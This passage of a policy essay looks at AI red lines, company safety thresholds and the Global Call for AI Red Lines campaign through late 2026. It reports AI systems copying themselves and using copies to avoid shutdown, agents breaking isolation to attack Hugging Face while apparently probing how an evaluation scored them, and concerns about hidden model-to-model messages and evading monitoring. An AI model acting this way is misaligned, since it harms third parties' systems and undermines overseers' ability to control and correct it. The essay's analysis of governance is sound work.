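| Copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Models made working copies of themselves in tests from December 2024 | Whether a copy counts when researchers asked for it and nobody tried to stop it | No known change of conduct |
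| Take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 | What "unduly" means | Pauses and inquiries, all about the break-in |
| Substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction | In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out serious help from one of its models, and OpenAI's models approached the company's threshold for biology | How much help is substantial | Extra safeguards, then release |
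| Carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in September 2026 | How large a loss counts, and whether a test can show it | A partial pause, extra safeguards, then release |
| "Consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | None in public, though OpenAI finds its models harder to monitor as they improve | Who would notice a success | Wider monitoring inside OpenAI |

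The wording of the weapons line is open to interpretation. Manheim complained that companies test for help with biological weapons and neglect chemical ones, and OpenAI does put biology first, using those results to judge both. A commenter replied that amateurs can't make chemical weapons because they lack the materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so a model's advice changes little. Manheim strongly disagreed. They were arguing about whether the help is substantial, and the scientists had not said how to measure that.

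The last column overstates the influence of the Beijing lines. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, it cited its own framework, which dates from December 2023, three months before the Beijing meeting. It did not mention the scientists' list in its announcements that summer. The Beijing statement may have influenced officials without leaving any record, but nobody has publicly tied an action to one of its five lines.

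### The self-replication dispute

On 9 December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan et al., 2024). They reported that two AI systems had each created a live, separate copy of themselves without human help. The system built on a Meta model succeeded in 50 percent of trials, and the one built on an Alibaba model in 90 percent. OpenAI and Google had recently rated their own flagship models at the lowest level of risk for this ability. The Fudan team said it had followed the companies' methods and that weaker models had copied themselves. It also reported that the systems could use copying to avoid shutdown, and called for international governance.

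Critics mostly accepted that the copying had happened but doubted that it mattered, because the models had duplicated a setup that already worked and nobody was trying to stop them. One reviewer called the ability trivial but plausibly proven, expected stronger models to do better, and could not find success rates for the shutdown experiments. Each model also had only ten trials, so the true success rate for the Meta system could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. This uncertainty hardly matters for a red line on what a system is able to do, because one success is enough to cross it.

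The more serious objection was about the definition. METR's stricter one also required a model to earn money and use it to obtain more computing power, which the Fudan systems had not attempted. Another reader pointed out that someone could pack a language model inside an ordinary computer virus and call the result self-replicating AI. The danger must therefore come from how well the system spreads, how hard it is to remove, or what it does once it has spread, rather than from copying alone.

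The Beijing wording, which twenty-four distinguished people signed, allows another objection because it didn't settle the first case that came up. It forbids copying "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers had told the models to copy themselves but hadn't helped them, so the models had approval without assistance. They had crossed the line if it forbids copying whenever either is missing, but not if it forbids copying only when both are missing.

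No government or company is known to have changed its conduct because of the paper. A pause would probably have achieved little for these two models, since Meta and Alibaba had already published them for anyone to download. Four months later, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and moved replication from the group of dangers it tracks most closely to a group it was still researching. OpenAI said its account of how replication could cause severe harm was not yet mature. The move may have had nothing to do with the Fudan paper, but it was the opposite of what the paper called for.

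OpenAI also set a very high threshold. Its definition covers a system that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So by 2026 people were using the same name for at least four different red lines.

| What counts as self-replication | Who used the definition | Position in late 2026 |
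|---|---|---|
| Making a separate, running copy without help | Pan and colleagues | Shown in December 2024 |
| Breaking into another machine and running a copy there | Air, Volkov and colleagues | Shown in May 2026, on deliberately vulnerable machines |
| Earning money and buying computing power to keep going | METR | No public demonstration |
| Surviving, resisting shutdown and causing severe harm | OpenAI | No public demonstration |

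Independent assessments have progressed through this table but have not reached the bottom. The AI Security Institute, probably the closest to a neutral judge, publishes scores but doesn't announce that a line has been crossed. Anthropic's October experiments suggest the gap is narrowing, though Anthropic is not independent.

Manheim's complaint about endless arguments over definitions fits this episode. But if the critics were right that copying files in a test is harmless, doing nothing in December 2024 was a sensible response, and we can learn little from the episode about how governments would react to something worse. It does show the risk of announcing a crossing before anyone has agreed on the test. The Fudan paper's central claim was correct on its own definition, but its warning led mainly to a dispute over vocabulary.

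### Thresholds with a written consequence

Companies have a better record than this on their lower thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which its policy required for models that could give people with basic technical training serious help in making biological or chemical weapons. The company had not established that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule it out.

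OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. In June 2025, as its models neared High in biology, the company described the testing and security it was adding, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A release followed that work, and in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again with added safeguards.

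Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month, was a harder case because the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff. Five of them at first thought the model had reached the AI research threshold or soon could. Anthropic had good reasons to go back to several of the five, who had given inconsistent answers, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But the standard of proof had changed since 2025, when doubt that a model was below the threshold was enough to bring in the safeguards. In 2026 the company talked to the staff who had such doubts until they no longer had them.

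The sample had changed too. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this one deliberately included staff from general research and maintenance roles. Those people may judge more soberly, or they may know less about what the model can do. Anthropic expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

On 24 February 2026 a rewritten version of Anthropic's policy took effect without the earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic could drop the pledge without any model having crossed a line. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported the change. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

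OpenAI had already withdrawn a line of its own. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through rules on how people use its products. The same revision let the company lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival.

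Some critics thought the remaining commitments were too loose to break. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High standard required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that would fit any level of danger. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the standard. An internal group of its leaders makes a recommendation, management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

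### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of these arrangements began with an incident that no written threshold had described. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

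According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then let work resume case by case under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Before the attack, its monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

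Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and found that its models had also breached real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This review is one of the clearer effects of the incident on another company.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report relaying TechCrunch's account, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI later held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. By 18 November it had concluded that developers should train frontier models without any live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

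### The promised halt

Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had defined that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Under its framework, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

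On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development until safeguards were in place, "as required" by the framework, but the framework required a halt.

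By 18 August OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold and many other projects remained paused, but some Astra training and evaluation was going ahead. The company was still rewriting the framework. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed.

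A defender could say that OpenAI kept its promise. The halt was due when a model reached Critical, and OpenAI had the safeguards by the time it formally rated Astra Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI also had only to specify safeguards, which it could do in days. It delayed its largest run, restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the prohibited cyber requests in its tests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

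I find the other reading more convincing. OpenAI's framework called for extreme caution even with models that the company only forecast would reach Critical, and it suspected as much on 7 August. By its own account, it spent the following weeks defining the new security requirements, so some Astra work continued before the Critical standard was complete. It made the formal designation only when that no longer required anyone to stop. A company that can choose when to declare a crossing can usually arrange for the consequence to be ready, or unnecessary, by then.

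The framework still had practical effects. Astra's developers worked under restrictions that would have seemed severe a year earlier. Outsiders could also compare OpenAI's conduct with the written text, and without it they could not have noticed that the company had softened the halt.

### Inquiries and bills

Congress responded to the July attack within days. A House bill reported on 23 July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to Altman (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He thought it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating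 OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senators from both parties made separate requests to the company (ABC News 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

None of this had produced a federal law by early December. The voluntary White House accord relies largely on internal and external auditors. AP expected Democrats to struggle even after they take control of Congress in January (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto. Lau and colleagues thought states might move faster.

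It is also unclear how much of the activity in Congress the attack caused. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced a frontier AI bill in June, before the attack, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another in September. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributed the general concern to the cyber incidents, but cited sources who said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the senators' bill. The attack and the resignation may each have drawn more attention because of the other.

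### What a handful of cases can show

The company cases sort roughly as follows. The verdicts rest mostly on what the companies disclosed about themselves.

| Company and threshold | Written consequence | What the company did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and chemical weapons, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards | Applied them while still unsure | Carried out |
| OpenAI, biology at High, 2025 | Safeguards before release | Added them | Carried out |
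| OpenAI, cybersecurity at High, February 2026 | Safeguards before release | Added them | Carried out |
| OpenAI, persuasion, April 2025 | Limits on release | Removed the category | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic, development without adequate safeguards, February 2026 | Pause | Dropped the pledge | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity at Critical, September 2026 | Halt until it had specified safeguards | Paused part of the work | Softened |
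| Anthropic, AI research, February 2026 | Stricter safeguards | Decided that the model fell short | Not triggered |

The companies carried out the consequences that still let them release the model. Of the two that would have stopped development altogether, Anthropic removed one and OpenAI softened the other. This is the expected pattern if companies decide which consequences to keep by how much they would lose by carrying them out. Both companies have cited competition as the difficulty. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complained of making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause.

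But that pause doesn't fit a simple explanation based on cost. It was probably OpenAI's most expensive safety measure of the year, and no published threshold required it. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, months after dropping its pledge to pause, and told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. So companies sometimes do more than they promised, and they can stop even when no written consequence requires it.

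The summer of 2026 allows a rough comparison of the two companies. OpenAI still had a written commitment to halt, and it held back its largest run. Anthropic no longer had one, and it argued in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's written commitment may explain the difference, but OpenAI had also just suffered the worse incident, which could explain it by itself. The contrast was also smaller than it first appeared, because Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

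Even within OpenAI, the causes of the slowdown are hard to separate. Its discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and its warning about Astra came 18 days apart. On 18 August it blamed both developments for the slowdown, but on 1 September it attributed the two-week pause to the attack. Altman credited the earlier promise, writing that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. The law was also changing. In May OpenAI (2026) had published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union, so regulators were already watching.

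There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Excluding the case that was not triggered, the companies carried out three of the six written consequences. Even if the six were independent, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. They are not independent, because all six come from two companies, and each learns from its own previous decisions and the other's. They are also not a fair sample, because the table would omit a company that quietly decided a model had not reached a threshold and published nothing.

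The scientists' lines provide no better comparison. Companies did more about their own thresholds than anyone did about the Beijing list, and a written consequence might be the reason. But companies also choose thresholds they expect to be able to tolerate, and they know their own models better than outside scientists do. A clearer test would need a company to reach a threshold that commits it in writing to a costly halt, with no scandal in the news and no rival close behind. That has not happened yet.

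## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic specified their thresholds, but the largest public campaign for red lines left that to governments. In September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. CeSIA organised it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The signatories gave governments 15 months, until the end of 2026, to reach an international agreement on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

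Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that the signatories included ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state, and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It predicted an "uphill battle" to turn the words into action. By July 2026 more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic's head of information security, the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and Andrew Yao, who had also signed the Beijing list.

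The signatories warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and a loss of human control, but they didn't specify what governments should forbid. At the launch, the FAQ on the campaign's website gave examples, including handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down. The organisers added that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats would have to define them.

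### Why the organisers named no line

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and was one of the two lead organisers, explained this choice in comments on LessWrong after the launch. He wrote that putting a specific red line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some of the wordings they considered would have done more harm than good. He expected a dedicated negotiation to produce the right wording.

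He also said that the organisers wanted the broadest and most influential coalition they could build, so they left out the word "extinction", which he thought would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which people who advised them found more concrete. The concern about putting off signatories probably applied to specific red lines too, since each one would have given somebody a reason not to sign.

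Even with no red lines to argue over, drafting the text and gathering signatures took about seven months, far longer than the team had planned. Some members had thought they could finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Segerie admitted that his own, more cautious estimate had also been far too short.

### The argument with Oliver Habryka

Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs LessWrong, thought the organisers had left out the only part that mattered, which was clear thresholds that should bring drastic action from regulators when crossed. He counted only such thresholds as red lines, and found almost none among the examples on the website. Mass surveillance already used AI, he said, many AI systems already passed themselves off as people, and AI had arguably met the example about weapons of mass destruction too. On self-replication, he saw models getting steadily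 better at the benchmarks, with no "Schelling threshold", a point that people would settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

Habryka then invented three red lines, which would forbid AI that threatens a substantial share of jobs, AI that communicates anything inaccurate, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies, but he found nothing in the campaign's approach that would rule them out. He concluded that the organisers really wanted a fairly narrow set of policies, and that the signatories might think they had endorsed very different things. He expected confusion and conflict once the details emerged.

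Segerie agreed that some possible lines were useless or even harmful, that lines on behaviour have a problematic grey area, and that negotiating them could be painful. But he denied that a line has to fall at a natural stopping point. He argued that nuclear power and aviation work to a maximum chance of catastrophe, which he put at 1 in 10,000 a year, and that this number is arbitrary, since regulators could have "added a zero or removed one". He wanted some threshold beyond which people must take extra care or stop. Without one, he feared, developers would reach superintelligence through a long series of small steps, none of which looked like the place to stop. He thought a technical body could work out the details and revise them as the science developed.

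He was right that an arbitrary line can work, as speed limits do. But nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from how often pumps and valves fail, and a regulator can refuse to license a plant that misses the safety target. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an AI model, and no international body could refuse to license one.

A nuclear plant also doesn't become ten times more powerful in a year. If a red line were set in terms of time horizon, and time horizons doubled every four months, raising the threshold tenfold would delay the crossing by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. That is almost as long as the campaign gave governments to negotiate the whole agreement. People will fight over where to set an arbitrary threshold if the choice determines whether they have a year to prepare or no time at all.

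Segerie's two defences are in some tension. If almost any threshold will do, the organisers could have picked one, and 200 famous signatures might have led everyone to settle on it. If bad wording does harm, the choice isn't arbitrary. He could answer that the number is arbitrary but what it measures isn't. One in 10,000 and one in 100,000 are both reasonable limits on the chance of a reactor accident, while a limit on the number of pumps would make no sense. But nobody had agreed what to measure for AI.

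### The Security Council and the Athens Roundtable

Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council about the call the week it launched. At the same session, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a ban within a year on lethal weapons that operate without human control, and said that AI must never make it easier to acquire prohibited weapons. Segerie was delighted. He said that almost all the council's members favoured regulating AI or setting red lines, and that diplomats had never discussed the idea so openly at such a high level.

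The extracts he published support a narrower claim. China and France both spoke about keeping autonomous weapons under human control, which the UN had already been discussing for more than a decade. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, although President Trump offered an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Most of these governments could support "red lines" because each could have different lines in mind. There was similar confusion on LessWrong, where Habryka criticised Guterres's sentence about prohibited weapons as if it were one of the campaign's lines, and Segerie had to explain that it wasn't.

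The press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines cited past agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. A LessWrong reader replied that the biological weapons treaty had no means of verification, and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. Segerie said the organisers knew this and had therefore asked for verification and enforcement. He thought an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to AI companies, would already help a great deal.

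The Future Society discussed which red lines to draw at its Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025. It invited 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from frontier AI companies and national safety institutes, to a closed session. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists 18 candidate red lines in seven areas, ranging from AI that encourages self-harm to AI that decides criminal sentences. Three of the 18 deal with models sending each other hidden messages. The candidates had notable support among participants, but not full consensus.

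By July 2026, the campaign had also added examples of red lines on children's safety and on persuasion beyond the level of human experts to its website.

On self-improvement, the experts faced the same difficulty as Habryka. They noted that AI systems were already helping to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would be arbitrary and contentious. Two of their proposals were more precise, and an inspector could check both. One would ban models that update their own parameters while in use. The other would deny advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud computing services. But companies mostly speed up their research by having one model write code and run experiments for the next, which the ban on self-updating models wouldn't prevent.

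Many participants feared that red lines would remain "purely symbolic" unless somebody could verify compliance. They also broadly agreed that it would be a mistake to wait for an ambitious treaty, because governments worried about competitiveness would probably avoid binding international limits. They thought it more practical to write safeguards into procurement, financing and the rules for particular industries, and to draft model laws that countries could adapt. One of the campaign's own organisers had invited these experts, who gave their views only ten weeks after the campaign asked for an enforceable international agreement.

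### Why self-improvement became the line

On 24 September 2026, a year after the Call's launch, CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect in proposing a specific red line. They said governments should use one independently verified threshold to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely.

Their main argument was that limiting AI self-improvement would preserve the time governments need to address AI's other dangers. AI Safety Connect and its partners wrote that AI was already advancing faster than institutions could respond. AI that improved itself would widen the gap. In the earlier calculation, self-improvement would shorten the doubling time, so every other red line would have to be set lower to give the same warning.

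The choice also made political sense. AI companies had themselves warned about self-improvement, and Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already asked them to limit it. Segerie had favoured a red line on self-improvement since 2025. When a LessWrong reader argued that superintelligence was the most important thing to ban, he replied that a line on self-improvement was meant to catch the precursors of superintelligence. In another comment, he wrote that AI still couldn't replicate across the internet at full scale, but that self-improvement was "only a few inches away".

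How close AI is to recursive self-improvement depends on how the term is defined. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that AI could not yet design, build and train its own successors without people driving each step. Fortune (2026) reported their evidence that it was getting closer. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Neither figure measures how much of the research AI could do by itself. In September Pachocki warned that advanced systems were nearing recursive self-improvement, according to *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed a lower threshold.

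The LessWrong reader who wanted a line on superintelligence had doubted that a line on self-improvement could work. Companies already used AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate other models. If the line banned only fully automated research, an aggressive company could keep one person to approve whatever the AI decided, which might hardly slow it down. If the line also covered partly automated research, someone would have to measure how autonomous a company's research was. The reader suggested limiting abilities instead, such as how well AI agents can run a small business over a long period.

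Others accepted the danger but doubted that governments could control it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called Anthropic "absolutely right to issue a warning", but argued that it had understated both the risks and the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling such systems. Participants at the Athens Roundtable expected governments and companies to invoke national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. They thought any universal line of this kind would first require coordination between the United States and China.

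This line is harder to verify than most because a company could cross it internally before releasing anything. The organisers therefore asked for an authority that also covers models used only inside companies, and for auditors who choose their own tests and publish the results. They wanted companies to report serious incidents quickly and publicly, and governments to be able to shut systems down.

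Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, put more weight on pressing companies immediately. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) urged countries to make AI companies limit self-improvement until researchers had made it safe, and to invest meanwhile in hardware that could verify a later deal between the United States and China. He also warned governments against shielding the companies from liability. His institute had also signed the organisers' statement, so they differed in emphasis.

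By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the new statement, compared with more than 200 people and 70 organisations at the launch of the original call. Segerie would have predicted a drop, since a named line gives people something to object to. But the comparison is weak evidence of how many original signatories would refuse, because the new statement had been public for only four days and was presented as coming from experts in AI governance.

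### What governments had agreed by early December

Three days before that statement, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The campaigners soon counted "more than 27 Heads of State and Government", which slightly overstated the number, since the first 22 included three foreign ministers and the President of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

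The leaders called on companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN member states to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They named no thresholds, so they too left the red lines undefined, and the only consequence they proposed for crossing one was a meeting of states. Their text is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The leaders also did not call outright for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

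It's hard to tell how much of this the campaign caused. The leaders cited warnings from scientists and executives, and recent cases of AI systems evading test safeguards and getting into real systems without authorisation. They didn't mention the Global Call or red lines.

The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In the same debate, Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. President Lula of Brazil wanted governments to regulate the technology companies, while President Macron supported stronger oversight but promised that France would compete in the AI race (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

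On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international safety standards. Dario Amodei named a specific ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The White House's Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

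The United States and China held their own talks. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither is known to have accepted a limit on its AI systems through these talks.

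The UN had been discussing autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, for much longer. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, but the process requires unanimity and the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). On 21 November, the countries at the meeting agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026.

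| Step | Who took part | What they agreed | Limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, September | 22 leaders at launch, more than 27 within days | To ask UN members to explore an institution | None named |
| US–China dialogue, September | Two governments | To keep talking | None known |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, November | More than 120 countries | To work on a possible accord by 2028 | None yet |

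Governments are almost certain to miss the campaign's deadline. The last event on the Athens Roundtable's calendar for 2026 was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and with the United States as host, an agreement on red lines there would be a great surprise. Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. On 24 November, Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, which also extends past the campaign's deadline (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

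### What the blank spaces cost

The Global Call drew no specific red lines, so no AI system could cross one and make people trust advocates less. It also attracted signatories who would probably have refused a more specific text, but it required very little of them. Pachocki could sign without committing OpenAI to anything, and his own proposal for common limits in November 2026 didn't name a first limit either.

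When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the organisers had no agreed line to judge the incident against. Their nearest example was a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of cyber agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, which doesn't clearly cover a break-in, during a test, at a company that hosts AI models. Governments reacted anyway, but a campaign with a published line on AI that attacks outside systems could have said on the day of the disclosure exactly what had happened and what it wanted governments to do about it.

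The Geneva talks show that naming a line isn't enough, since campaigners against autonomous weapons have had a specific demand for years and also missed their deadline. But they can list the countries that want a treaty and those that block it. Supporters of the Global Call can't make such a list, because hardly any government has had to accept or reject a particular line. Advocates who don't know which governments oppose them, or over what, will struggle to decide whom to persuade.

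The organisers were perhaps right to begin with a broad call, but they may have waited too long to propose specific lines. Segerie always described the call as a first step. Soon after the launch he agreed that the next step was to push for concrete lines, and he had already run a workshop to choose among them. Yet the statement on self-improvement came 12 months into the 15-month campaign, which left governments 14 weeks to negotiate. Organisers who give governments a deadline could give themselves an earlier one for publishing their proposed wording.

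### A deadline is a line too

The campaign's deadline will clearly have passed on 1 January 2027, whereas people can dispute whether AI has reached a given capability. Because the organisers presented the deadline as a demand, a missed deadline will be almost no evidence of whether they were right about the danger. It may still add to the expectation of inaction that worries Manheim.

In their September statement, the organisers recalled that they had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. They didn't say that governments would miss the date, and they set no new one. They asked governments to open negotiations "now". In 2025, Segerie had suggested a different measure of success when he told Habryka that 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized". That is a reasonable standard for a campaign that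 wants attention. But the public heard a deadline, and letting it pass without comment would look like moving a red line after it has been crossed.

The organisers could instead publish a list on the January date showing which governments had signed the leaders' call, which had blocked binding rules in Geneva, and which had taken a position on self-improvement. They could also set a new deadline and say in advance what they will do if governments miss that one too.

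## Graded lines and lines with written consequences

A single red line has to be low enough to give governments time to respond and high enough that they take a crossing seriously. The simplest proposal for meeting both needs adds a lower line that triggers harder testing and preparation, while only the higher line triggers a halt. Other proposals state in writing what happens when a line is crossed, or limit the probability of harm instead of what a system can do.

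### An alarm below the limit

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) called the lower level a "yellow line". Models below it would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous checks because they might be close to a red line.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, included graded lines in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework as an example for developers to adopt. The framework's red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, and its yellow lines are specific threat scenarios that could lead to them. Assessors place a model in a green, yellow or red zone based on where people will use it, who or what could cause harm with it, and what it can do.

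A second version of the framework followed in July 2026. That November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to models that anyone can download and modify. Concordia AI wrote the adaptation with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models.

| Zone | General version, 2025 | Downloadable models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine release, with monitoring | Full release |
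| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled release | Staged release, or access for vetted users only |
| Red | Suspend development or release until the risk is under control | Suspend release; if the model is already out, others must limit the harm |

A developer can leave the red zone by reducing the risk, so these red lines work more like capability thresholds than like permanent prohibitions.

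Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. A few models that reason at length before answering were in the yellow zone for self-replication or strategic deception. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks.

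Advocates could announce a yellow crossing without losing much trust, for the same reason as with the early-warning line in the earlier invented example.

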